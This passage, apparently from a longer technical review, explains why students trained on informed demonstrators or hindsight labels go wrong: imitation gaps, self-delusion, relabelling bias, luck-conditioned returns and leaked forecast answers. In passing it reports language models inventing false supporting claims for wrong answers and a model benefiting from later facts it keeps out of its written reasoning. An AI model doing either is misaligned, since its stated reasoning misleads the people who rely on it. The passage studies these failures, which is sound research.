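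If the student receives rewards during training, it can discover by trial and error what the demonstrator never shows. The common approach is to imitate first and use reinforcement learning afterwards, but Weihs and colleagues designed a task with four doors on which this fails. The first door always gives a reward of 1, but the agent must first enter a fixed ten-digit code made of 0s, 1s and 2s (59,049 possibilities). Of the other three doors, one gives 2 and two give −2. These three rewards change places every episode, and only the demonstrator knows which door has which reward.

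The demonstrator always picks the door worth 2. Under the averaging formula, the clone picks among those three doors at random and scores an average of $(2-2-2)/3=-0.67$. The imitation methods scored about −0.6, slightly better than the formula predicts, as expected when reporting the best of ten training settings. Reinforcement learning alone scored 0 because it never found the code, and imitation followed by reinforcement learning scored −0.17 at best.

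Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1, the most that anyone can reliably earn without the demonstrator's knowledge. For each situation it mixes the two kinds of training with a weight $w$:

$$w\times(\text{imitation loss})+(1-w)\times(\text{reward loss}),\qquad w=e^{-\alpha d}.$$

The method computes $d$ by adding a second output to the student's network and training it purely by imitation, so that it approximates the averaged policy. $d$ is the KL divergence between the demonstrator's action and this output, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly a mismatch turns imitation off. At the choice of doors, the second output assigns each of the three doors a probability of 1/3, so $d=\ln 3$ and $w=3^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha=4$, the smallest value in the search, $w$ is 1/81, so the student learns almost entirely from reward. The keypad code never changes, so the second output can learn to match an optimal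 demonstrator's entries, $d$ falls to zero, and the student copies the code.

ADVISOR also did well in a dark maze with rivers of lava, where the agent can flip a switch to turn on the light. The demonstrator doesn't need the light, so it never touches the switch. In the version where the light stays on once switched on, ADVISOR scored 0.8 out of 1 and every other type of method scored 0. Results in realistic 3D buildings were more mixed. When the task was to walk to a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, against 79% for reward alone and 77% for imitation alone. When the task was to find a named object, it succeeded 30% of the time, against 32% for reward alone.

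ADVISOR requires a reward function and a great deal of practice. It stops imitation from doing harm where the student can't copy the expert, but it doesn't teach the student to search there, so the student still has to find the light switch by chance.

### Putting a price on exploration

Vuorio and colleagues designed a method for cases where nobody can supply a reward. It first infers from the demonstrations what the demonstrator is trying to achieve, which in the tiger puzzle is to reach the gold and avoid the tiger. The demonstrations contain no listening, so the method can't infer from them what listening is worth. Instead, the designer has to choose a prior, a probability distribution set in advance, over $k$, the reward for exploring as a fraction of the largest reward. Finally, the method computes the policy with the best expected result, given these rewards and the student's uncertainty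 about the tiger.

The choice of $k$ matters. Vuorio and colleagues tried a range of priors on the tiger puzzle with unreliable hearing, training ten agents for each. With a low average $k$, the agents listened little and met the tiger more often. As $k$ approached 1, they listened longer and found the gold more often, but at exactly 1 they listened forever. The pattern was the same in a larger maze, which the agent observes as an image, and a range of middle values there worked about as well as a hand-made reward.

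The solution therefore requires the designer to provide a simulator, list the states in which exploration is possible, and set the prior. The experiments also used the true formula for updating beliefs about the hidden fact, which would have to be approximated in a larger problem. Vuorio and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that the problem has no solution without some prior information about the penalty for exploring. That seems right, because a demonstrator who never listens behaves the same way whether the penalty for listening is 1 or 1,000.

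### Making the teacher easier to copy

Mammadov and colleagues change the teacher instead of the student. Their method, RAIL, trains two encoders, networks that turn an observation into a short list of numbers. One encoder takes the teacher's observation, and the other takes the student's observation of the same moment. They are trained to produce the same list while keeping different moments distinguishable. Anything only the teacher can see tends to drop out of the lists, because the student's encoder cannot match it. The teacher then learns the task by reinforcement learning, using these lists alone. At deployment, the student uses the same policy with its own encoder.

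They tested it on four tasks, with five training runs per method. In Corners, the agent starts in the middle of a 9×9 grid and has 60 steps to reach the correct corner. Only an ordinary teacher knows which corner that is. In TunnelVision, the teacher sees all the neighbouring squares, while the student sees only the three ahead and has to turn to look for obstacles. CollectHealth is a 3D navigation task. The first three columns give success rates and the last gives total reward.

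| | Corners | TunnelVision | CollectHealth | QuarterCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary informed teacher | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2,187 |
| Student, behaviour cloning | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.28 | −268 |
| Student, DAgger | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.84 | −484 |
| Student, RAIL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 2,510 |
| Student, reward alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1,824 |

The clone's 0.24 in Corners is about what an agent would get by picking a corner at random and never trying another. When Mammadov and colleagues gave the students the teacher's information, every imitation method matched or approached the teacher, so the students seem to have failed because they lacked that information.

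They also checked that the teacher's encoded observation no longer contained the hidden fact. A separate network predicting the target corner from that encoding was right 25.4% of the time, and chance is 25%. The same kind of network predicted the agent's own position perfectly. The separation is fragile, though. When they let reinforcement learning adjust the encoders too, information about the target returned to the encoding because it helps the teacher. The teacher still scored 1.00 in Corners, but the student's score dropped to 0.28.

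A teacher that can't see the target has to learn by trial and error how to search for it. In the two grid tasks, the final score with such a teacher is no better than when the student is trained directly on reward. RAIL does better when the student's observations are complicated, because the teacher can learn from simple ones. RAIL requires matched observations from the teacher's and the student's points of view, and Mammadov and colleagues give no guarantee that the student can reproduce everything the teacher learns.

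One can also build a demonstrator that knows less from the start. In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) did this for a robot that has to find as many objects of a given kind, such as chairs, as it can within a fixed number of steps. One expert knew where every object was and planned the best route. Another knew only the rooms it had entered, what it could see through doorways, and which objects each kind of room tends to contain. The fully informed expert found more objects than the other expert, but with 2,000 steps in buildings that weren't in the training data, its student found only 65.5% of the reachable objects, compared with 72.7% for the less informed expert's student.

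The two experts also differ in whether they plan by room or by object, so information may not explain the whole difference. But a third student, which copied a simple rule for exploring unmapped areas, found 68.5%, and that rule doesn't use the objects' locations either. This repair only works if somebody can write a demonstrator that searches well without the answer. For a lock, the demonstrator just has to count from 0 to 9, but for a hard mathematics problem, writing one may be as difficult as solving the problem.

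## Self-delusion: taking one's own guess as evidence

The student that best clones the demonstrator weights each possible hidden fact $s$ by its probability given the history, which includes past actions. In the recordings, those actions are evidence about $s$, because the demonstrator knew $s$ when choosing them. When the student acts for itself, it chooses without knowing $s$, so its actions give no evidence about $s$. Recordings alone don't teach the student this difference, so it treats its own guesses as the choices of someone who knew $s$. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this self-delusion with a game called prize-or-frog.

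### The prize and the frog

One of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. The prize is in box $\theta$, which is 1 or 2 with equal probability. An expert who knows $\theta$ always opens box $a = \theta$. Half the records therefore show box 1 and a prize, the other half show box 2 and a prize, and none shows a frog.

Someone watching the expert open box 1 can work out where the prize is before seeing inside. The probability that the expert opens box 1 is $1\times\tfrac12+0\times\tfrac12=\tfrac12$, so by Bayes' rule

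$$P(\theta=1\,|\,a=1)=\frac{P(a=1\,|\,\theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{P(a=1)}=\frac{1\times\frac12}{\frac12}=1.$$

A model trained on the records learns to make this inference, and as a prediction about the expert it is correct.

When the model plays, it isn't given $\theta$, so it opens each box half the time, as in the records. Whichever box it opens, it applies what it learned from the records and predicts the prize with probability 1, but half the time the box contains a frog.

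The correct calculation must distinguish seeing something happen from making it happen. Seeing a stranger carry an umbrella is evidence of rain, but handing the stranger an umbrella is not. Causal theorists call the second case an intervention and write it with the do-operator, as $P(\text{rain}\,|\,\mathrm{do}(\text{umbrella}))$. The first case is ordinary conditioning.

To intervene on $a$, replace the expert's rule $P(a|\theta)$ with a rule $Q(a)$ that ignores $\theta$, such as a coin toss. Then $Q$ cancels:

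$$P(\theta=1\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a=1))=\frac{Q(1)\times\frac12}{Q(1)\times\frac12+Q(1)\times\frac12}=\frac12.$$

The predicted chance of a prize is now also one half. The action still affects what happens next, since opening a box reveals its contents, but it no longer counts as evidence of where somebody put the prize.

This calculation relies on knowing that the prize was in place before anyone chose. Suppose instead that a host waits for the player's choice and then puts the prize in that box. Choosing box 1 now causes the prize to be there, so $P(\theta=1\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a=1))$ is 1. The records would look the same in both games, so we could not tell from them which game was played, however many we had.

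### Many rounds

With several rounds, Ortega and colleagues' rule is to treat past actions as interventions and past observations as evidence. If $\theta$ stays fixed, the student's belief after $t$ rounds should be

$$P(\theta\,|\,\mathrm{do}(a_{1:t}),o_{1:t})\;\propto\;P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{t}P(o_i\,|\,\theta,a_i),$$

where $o_i$ is what the student observed after action $a_i$, and $\propto$ means "proportional to". A model trained on recordings effectively multiplies in another factor, $P(a_i|\theta)$, for each round. That factor is the evidence an expert's choice would have given.

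To act on the correct belief, the student draws one value of $\theta$ at random with these probabilities and does what the expert would do if that value were true. It then observes the result, updates its belief and draws again. With this procedure, called Thompson sampling, the student tries different actions while it is uncertain, and under broad conditions its behaviour converges to the expert's.

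Ortega and colleagues' only experiment uses a simulated slot machine with five levers (a five-armed bandit). The best lever pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which lever is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10%.

Suppose the student pulls lever 3 first and gets nothing. Its belief that lever 3 is best should fall from 20% to

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+4\times0.75}=\frac1{13}\approx 8\%.$$

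With the extra factor it rises instead:

$$\frac{0.6\times0.25}{0.6\times0.25+4\times0.1\times0.75}=\frac13\approx 33\%.$$

An expert is six times as likely to pull lever 3 if it is the best lever than if it isn't, and a pull of lever 3 is three times as likely to fail if it isn't the best. The deluded student treats its own pulls as an expert's, so each failed pull doubles its odds for lever 3 against any given rival. After three failures, it gives lever 3 a 67% chance of being the best, when the chance should be below 1%.

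The paper prints three runs of 20 pulls for each rule. In one run with the wrong rule, the student pulled lever 3 nineteen times and won five times, although lever 1 was best. In another, the student settled on lever 2, and in the third it happened to settle on lever 1. All three runs with the correct rule had mostly settled on lever 1 by the end. These are simulations from known probabilities, with no trained network, so they show what a perfect learner would do with each rule but don't show that real networks learn the wrong one.

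*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) tested that on the same slot machine. A recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier rounds, was trained to copy the expert. Every update used fresh recordings, so a shortage of data couldn't explain the results. When the expert pulled the levers, the network's predictions closely matched the conditioning formula, which is correct in that case. When the network pulled them itself, it still followed that formula and did much worse than the expert.

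### Teaching a network the difference

Ortega and colleagues propose two kinds of training signal. For observations they use what they call factual teaching: the student predicts what will happen, and its loss depends on what did happen. For actions they use counterfactual teaching, which works as follows:

1. The student gives a probability for each action the expert might take.
2. It draws its own action from those probabilities, and the environment responds to that action.
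3. The expert, who knows $\theta$, reveals what it would have done in the student's place.
4. The student's loss is the log-loss on the expert's action. The expert's action then drops out of the history, and the student's stays in.

In prize-or-frog with several rounds, the student might open box 1 and find the frog. The expert then names box 2. Over many games, the student's first choice is right half the time, so the student learns from the training data that its own choice is no evidence of where the prize is, but that finding the frog is strong evidence. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough network learns the intervention formula.

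The procedure closely resembles DAgger, whose usual purpose is to cover situations missing from the recordings. A student that copied perfectly wouldn't need DAgger for that. Self-delusion is a separate reason to ask the expert, and it remains no matter how large the network and dataset are.

The expert has to be available during training, and a log can't replace it. Suppose the log entry is "box 1, prize" and the student chooses box 2. The log doesn't show what was in box 2. Switching to a record that starts with box 2 doesn't help, because that record comes from a game where the prize was in box 2. Ortega and colleagues point out that this problem remains even if the log contains every possible sequence, because the hidden fact determined which sequences occurred.

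Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues prove an exception under strong assumptions. The hidden fact must stay fixed within each recording, the recordings must be infinitely many and infinitely long, and each must contain every action in every situation infinitely often. The student can then learn from each recording how that world responds to every action, and find the recordings whose worlds respond as its own does. The five-lever expert, who tries every lever now and then, would meet the condition on actions. The prize-or-frog expert never opens the wrong box, so even an infinite log of its choices would not meet it.

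Their practical method needs no expert on call, but it does let the student act in the environment. Since the student chooses its exploratory actions without the hidden fact, a second network can learn from them what the responses alone reveal. In three simulated control tasks, including a lunar lander whose left and right engine controls were sometimes swapped, this matched DAgger twice and came close the third time. Plain cloning did much worse. (They had added noise to the tasks so that the expert's actions would be a more tempting clue than the environment's responses.)

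### When recordings are enough

If the student can see everything the expert acts on, conditioning and intervening give the same answer and self-delusion can't occur. Ortega and colleagues add that the effect should be negligible in the many domains where observations quickly reveal the task. For example, a walking robot can tell that it is on ice when its feet slip.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, mapped the cases in between. They used five levers again, but with an expert who pulls the wrong lever at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{exp}}$ and with right-or-wrong feedback that is false at a rate $\epsilon_{\text{obs}}$. For a student that conditions on its own actions, each pull of a lever multiplies that lever's odds against any given rival by

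$$\frac{4(1-\epsilon_{\text{exp}})}{\epsilon_{\text{exp}}},\qquad\text{and negative feedback divides them by}\qquad\frac{1-\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}{\epsilon_{\text{obs}}}.$$

Negative feedback lowers the student's confidence only if the second number is larger. Lecture slides by Drew Bagnell, a co-author of the paper, include single runs of 100 pulls that fit this arithmetic:

| Expert's errors | False feedback | A pull multiplies the odds by | Negative feedback divides them by | What the clone did |
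|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 396 | 19 | Pulled the same wrong lever 98 times |
| 20% | 5% | 16 | 19 | Pulled the right lever about 70 times |
| 1% | never | 396 | no limit | Pulled the right lever 98 times |

The comparison gives only an approximate boundary, because false positive feedback matters too. But it explains why Swamy and colleagues found sharp transitions, where a small change in either error rate determines whether the clone recovers or repeats its first guess for 2,000 rounds. It also explains the odd result that an expert who makes more mistakes can be a better teacher. If experts often pull the wrong lever, a pull is weak evidence that the lever is right, so the clone gives less weight to its own pulls.

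Students trained with the expert's answers on their own histories matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. Swamy and colleagues prove more generally that, over a long run, the average loss per step for these students is at most $\epsilon H$, where $\epsilon$ is the error that remains after a long history and $H$ bounds the expert's added loss when recovering from a mistake. If the hidden fact can eventually be inferred from the history, $\epsilon$ goes to zero and early mistakes stop mattering. For a clone, the corresponding bound adds up the errors from every step, including the first ones, and in some problems the loss is that large.

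In one robot task, a simulated animal had to run at a target speed that only the expert knew, though the student could tell whether it was running too fast or too slow. Seeing the last five time steps should have helped the student work out the target, but it made students trained by behavioral cloning perform worse on average. It did not have this effect on students trained with DAgger.

Repetition alone doesn't prove self-delusion, though. Bagnell's slides quote self-driving researchers warning that a network may learn to stop at a sign only if it has already begun to slow down, and so never stop. The sign is in plain view, so the network can fail this way without any hidden fact, simply by copying its previous action.

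Correcting the self-delusion does not close the imitation gap either. Thompson sampling imitates informed experts, who never listen for the tiger or turn on the light because they already know the answer. Bagnell's slides accordingly list tasks that require deliberate exploration as cases where querying the expert fails.

### A measure of delusion

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* and removed most of it without an expert. In their game, a padlock opens when 15 two-way switches match a code. The first ten digits are the same in every game and the last five change. The expert knows all 15, so it opens the padlock by flipping only the switches that don't match.

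They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on records of the expert. It could learn the ten fixed digits but had to guess the other five. Once it had flipped some of the last switches, it predicted that the padlock would open, because in the records it always had. Their delusion measure is the KL divergence between the probability that the model gives to the padlock opening next and the true probability. It came to 1.3863. (For scale, that is $\ln 4$, the value for a model that is certain of something with a true chance of one in four, if the model's probabilities come first in the formula.)

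Further training on the model's own attempts, with failures labelled as such, reduced the measure to 0.1773. As with counterfactual teaching, this works because the model generated those actions without access to the code, so the actions no longer predict it.

The model became much better at predicting whether the padlock would open, but its success rate at opening it rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained on random play alone succeeded 0.05% of the time, so the expert's records still helped with the ten digits that never change. To find the other five, a model has to try new combinations systematically, which requires more than predicting that its last guess may be wrong.

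### From levers to written reasoning

In a conversation with a language model, the user's words are observations and the model's own words are actions. Most of the text the model learned from was written by people who knew things that weren't on the page. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked who wrote a paper and guesses "Maxwell". The model then predicts the next words from a text that names Maxwell as the author. People who name a paper's author usually know who wrote it, so the model continues as if Maxwell did.

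The same argument applies to reasoning. Suppose half the integrals in a collection can be solved by substitution and the other half by integration by parts, and a student can't tell which is which by looking. Answer-shown traces always open with the method that works. A student trained on them opens with substitution half the time, and in every trace it has read, that opening led to success. So it has reason to expect success, and to write the steps that would lead there, even when the algebra is going badly. Answer-blind traces would have opened with the wrong method half the time and then switched, so the opening would not have been evidence that the method works.

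A model that treated its own words as interventions could still use its written reasoning. If it wrote that $17\times6=102$, it could use the 102 in the next line. It would only have to stop inferring that whoever wrote "substitute" had grounds for doing so.

This argument requires a model to be swayed too much by its own text, and there is good evidence that this happens. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, to choose which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then asked again, either showing the model its first answer or hiding it, sometimes with advice from a fictitious second model. Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was shown. With no advice, it never changed an answer it could see, and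 its confidence was 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. With the answer hidden, its confidence was almost exactly right. Self-delusion predicts this effect, because the model's own answer contained no new information. Simple copying doesn't explain it, because in an easier task the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the experimenters had presented as its own.

Older models also invented support for their guesses. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) found in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that GPT-4 would say that 9677 isn't prime and then give the false factorisation $13\times745$. When asked separately whether 13 was a factor, it said no. When asked about their false supporting claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of them as false and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Both models nearly always began their answers with "yes" or "no", and they made far fewer errors when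 asked to reason first.

The argument also requires that this happens because the authors knew more than the model, and the evidence for that is much weaker. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers a rival explanation. Tsui placed the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and tested 14 open models that had no special training in reasoning. On average, they were 64.5% less successful at reaching the right answer when the error was in their own reply. Tsui attributes this to fine-tuning data in which the typical response contains no words such as "wait" or "however". Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the difference by 76%, and adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89% without any training.

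The two explanations overlap, since authors who know the answer have little to correct. But an author who didn't know it and edited out the mistakes afterwards would leave the same clean text, so we can't tell from Tsui's result which kind of author is responsible. The effect is also smaller for errors that models make on their own. When Tsui presented those errors as the user's, the models caught only 4% to 11% of them, and some of the rest must have been too hard for the models to catch.

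Another possible explanation, at least for small models, is that they simply repeat whatever action is most frequent. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, gave models a history of lever pulls chosen at random, with one lever repeated many times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent lever 96% of the time regardless of its reward, while a model with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. Because the pulls were random, how often a lever was pulled carried no information about whether it was the best one. The small model was therefore wrong to follow frequency, but its choices don't show whether it inferred an expert or merely continued a pattern.

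The model may also decide before it writes the decision down. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, navigate a small maze. When they pasted in reasoning from a different decision and forced an immediate choice, the choice followed the pasted text, so written reasoning does influence the choice. But in normal runs, the model's preferred move had usually settled halfway through the reasoning. When the text contained an explicit commitment to a move, the preference had nearly always settled first, typically 523 tokens earlier. Writing down the choice can't have caused a preference that already existed, although earlier sentences may have. The model could also see the whole maze, so there was no hidden information for it to be deluded about.

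For language models, the link from informed authors to misplaced confidence is still an extrapolation from tasks with levers and padlocks. Douglas and colleagues list full-scale language models as the next step. A direct test would train two students on the same problems, with traces matched for length, correctness and number of corrections. Only one student's traces would come from authors who had seen the answers. The experimenter would then insert the same arbitrary first step into both students' work and count how many lines each wrote before abandoning it.

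## Labels written after the outcome was known

With a hindsight label, the extra information comes from somebody who labels the record after seeing the outcome. Whoever acted may have known no more than the student does, whereas the demonstrator in the tiger and padlock games knew the hidden fact when it acted.

Labels written after the outcome was known often do no harm. Suppose three in ten patients with a certain faint shadow on a scan turn out to have a tumour. The biopsy result is a hindsight label, but it only records what happened, so a student that learns to predict it will correctly give these shadows a 30% probability of being a tumour. Hindsight does spoil the marks of a radiologist who goes back to the scans after reading the results, because those marks are supposed to describe what somebody could have seen beforehand.

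### Relabelling a failure as a success

Hindsight labels can also teach a student things it would hardly learn otherwise. A robot that learns by trial and error learns almost nothing from its rewards until it succeeds, which may never happen. In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) give the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further to the right. Their method therefore stores each attempt at least twice, once with the goal the agent was pursuing and once with a goal it reached, and trains on both.

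"Hindsight Experience Replay" tested relabelling on a string of bits, where each move flips one bit and the agent has to match a target string. With 40 bits there are about a trillion strings, so an agent that moves at random will practically never hit the target. A standard learning algorithm solved the task with up to 13 bits, and with relabelling it solved the task with 50. Relabelling also let a simulated robot arm learn to push a box, slide a puck to a spot beyond its reach, and lift a box to a point in the air, all almost perfectly. The same algorithm solved none of these three tasks without relabelling.

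This relabelling is sound because the goal affects which moves the agent chooses but not what those moves do. Flipping the seventh bit has the same result whatever string the agent wanted. The same moves from the same start also always reach the same string, so the relabelled record correctly shows how to reach it. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that the method is unbiased if every action has only one possible result and the agent can reach every goal from every start.

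Blier and Ollivier also proved that relabelling can fail when chance is involved. Their counterexample adds an action that sends the agent to a random place and freezes it there. Suppose a button locks the agent into one of 100 rooms at random. Relabelling treats whichever room the agent reached as the goal, so the button succeeds in every relabelled record. If half the training records have relabelled goals and half have the original ones, the button seems to work 50.5% of the time, when it really works 1% of the time. In their experiment, the agent learned to always choose the random action.

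*USHER* (2022) corrects this bias by weighting the records to account for how relabelling selected them, which raised success rates in a range of random environments. Blier and Ollivier also have unbiased methods, but in environments with no randomness these are less efficient than plain relabelling.

### Asking for a payoff that came from luck

Some methods label each record with its total reward (the "return") and train a model to predict the action from the situation and the return. They then choose actions by giving the model the current situation and a high return. Decision Transformer is a popular method of this kind.

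Suppose a safe action always pays 1, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The training data contain 1,000 tries of each. About 50 of the gambles paid 10, and no safe action ever did, so

$$P(\text{gamble}\,|\,\text{payoff }10)=\frac{0.05\times\frac12}{0.05\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1.$$

When you ask the model for a payoff of 10, it always gambles and earns 0.5 on average. If you ask for only 1, it takes the safe action and earns 1. A million more records wouldn't help, because the model has already learned the correct probability. The 950 losing gambles are in the data, but under the label "payoff 0", so they have no influence on what the model does when you ask for 10. Cloning only the best-paid records has the same effect. (As in self-delusion, the error is to read a fact about the records as a fact about what the action brings about.)

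Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analysed this failure with a gambling game in which three actions appear equally often in the training records. One action always pays 1. Another has a 50% chance of paying 1, but its losses bring its average down to −2.5. A model asked for a payoff of 1 picks this bad action a third of the time and averages −0.17.

They proved that, with unlimited data, a model of this kind can reliably achieve a goal $z$ only if

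$$P(s_t\,|\,s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z)=P(s_t\,|\,s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}),$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and the $a$'s are the actions before it. In words, knowing a record's label must not help anyone predict how the environment responded to the actions. The label "payoff 10" fails badly, since a gamble wins 5% of the time in general and 100% of the time under that label.

Their repair, ESPER, replaces each record's payoff with an average:

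1. A network sorts the records into groups. Its training rewards it if the group helps to predict the agent's actions, and penalises it if the group helps a second network to predict the environment's responses.
2. Another network learns the average payoff of each group.
3. The final model learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In the invented example, every gamble would get the label 0.5 and every safe action the label 1, so asking for the highest label gives the safe action. In the published gambling game, ESPER earned the maximum of 1.0 and the ordinary return-conditioned model −0.02. In a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, where the score is the chance of winning, ESPER reached 0.81 and the ordinary model 0.57. Going from 5% of the data to all 5 million steps didn't improve the ordinary model. (For the game Connect Four, Paster and colleagues give the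 ordinary model's best score as 0.8 in one place and 0.2 in another. ESPER's 0.99 beats both.)

ESPER has to learn to predict the environment, so it may fail where prediction is hard. The problem had been easy to miss because the usual benchmarks, such as simulated walking and Atari games, involve little or no chance.

### People who know the ending

Human labellers have a related weakness. Knowing how something ended changes how likely the ending seems to them. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes three experiments with students in Israel.

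In the first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as the British campaign against the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred. The sentence named a different outcome for each group, so three of the four groups read something false. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8% on average, and students who were told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability when they were told it had occurred, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

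Being told an outcome also changed which facts students thought mattered. According to the account, the British officers learned caution only after serious setbacks. Students who read that the British won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.28 for students who were given no outcome and 4.11 for those who read that the Gurkhas won. Anyone who explains an event afterwards is under the same influence when choosing evidence.

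The other two experiments tested whether people can set the outcome aside. Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened, and their answers still shifted by an average of 9.2 points. When students had to guess the answers of others who didn't know the outcome, the shift was 8.7. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8. Fischhoff suggests that people may work backwards from the outcome, as when solving a maze from the exit, which can hide the wrong turns they might have taken from the entrance.

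Giving an outcome a higher probability after learning that it happened can be reasonable. Fischhoff concedes that someone who hears that the Gurkhas won has learned something about wars of that kind. But this can't justify the higher probabilities in the later results, where the task was to say what a person who hadn't heard the outcome would have thought.

FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The success, by Chen and colleagues (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 people. Seda and colleagues (2025) failed to replicate the paper and concluded that its replicability was low. The bias may well be real, but it isn't safe to assume that other labellers would show the same I-would-have-known-it effect of nine or ten points.

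### Forecasts of events that have already happened

Researchers who build language-model forecasters usually test them on questions that already have answers, so that they don't have to wait months for events to happen. They often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) describe several ways the outcome can reach the forecaster.

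Even the choice of questions can reveal the answer. If somebody in 2025 tests a forecaster on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have been known before 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

Search is a bigger source of leaked answers. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's date filter on 393 settled questions, excluding anything published after each question opened. For 41% of the questions, at least one page still gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo's filter, the figure was 55%. For a 2021 question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the filtered results included a 2016 article whose sidebar mentioned a launch in December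 2023.

The open model gpt-oss-120b then answered 93 questions about events that happened after its training. It scored 0.108 (lower is better) with pages that heavily leaked the outcomes, 0.242 with clean pages, and 0.244 with no pages. In this test, almost all the apparent benefit of searching came from the leaks.

The model may also remember the outcome from its training, and telling it to forget works poorly, as it did with Fischhoff's students. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) found that a model can keep later facts out of its written reasoning and still score better because of them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) likewise reports that prompting doesn't prevent leaks, and proposes splitting the model's explanation into separate claims and checking the date of each. That should catch a later fact that the model states, but it may miss one that raises the model's probability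 without appearing in the explanation.

Scores can also reward luck. Paleka and colleagues imagine a forecaster in September 2024 who assumes that one side will win the American presidential election and bases every prediction for 2025 on that. If the assumption is right, this forecaster will beat an honest one who allowed for both results. Anyone who tests many models and keeps the top scorer may therefore be choosing one that made a risky bet and got lucky.

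Leaked answers do more damage in training than in testing, because the model being trained learns to rely on them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, had a language model write forecasting questions for training from about 248,000 news articles. One question, made the same way from a later article, was about who would be the new prime minister of Ukraine by 17 July 2025. Using the outcome as the label is harmless, since it only records what happened. But the language model had read the articles when it wrote the questions, and over 40% of the selected questions contained the answer, despite instructions to avoid this. An 8-billion-parameter model got worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved when trained on 30,000 with the leaks removed.

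Even when each question is clean on its own, the answer to one can give away the answer to another. Training a model on who won an election, for example, gives it information about who won the primaries. Paleka and colleagues point out that sorting the questions by date doesn't fully solve this, because the model then learns only to forecast a short way ahead.

Knowing the outcome has mostly done harm so far, but *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit. The paper trained a model to predict whether an announced company merger will go through. The training data covered 1,244 past deals, with forecasts and reasoning written by a model that knew how each deal had ended and could therefore pick out the evidence that deserved the most weight. On 404 later deals, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.151 (weighted so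 that completed and failed deals count equally), better than the 0.199 for probabilities derived from share prices. Without the hindsight guidance, its score was worse by 0.032.

This probably works because the writer's information was about old deals but the lesson applies to new ones. The writer may blame one failed merger on a detail that didn't matter. Over a thousand deals, a detail that keeps appearing in the explanations is more likely to predict failure, and the student can look for it in advance. But the result is about the forecasts and doesn't establish that a careful analyst would have given the same reasons at the time. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark that grades forecasters' reasoning against accounts compiled after the event, includes a similar warning that a good grade means agreement with hindsight and doesn't prove that the causes are right.

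### Would the label have been the same beforehand?

A label separates a good decision from a lucky one only if it would have been the same when written before the outcome was known. "Payoff 10" fails this test because the gamble was worth 0.5 beforehand. ESPER's averages pass. The relabelled bit strings also pass, since anyone who knew the rules could have worked out where the moves would lead. A biopsy result can't pass, but it doesn't need to, because it isn't used to judge a decision. Reasoning written from a known solution does need to pass. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026), which trains models on ideas extracted from solutions, concedes that such ideas may not suit a model that has to find the solution itself.

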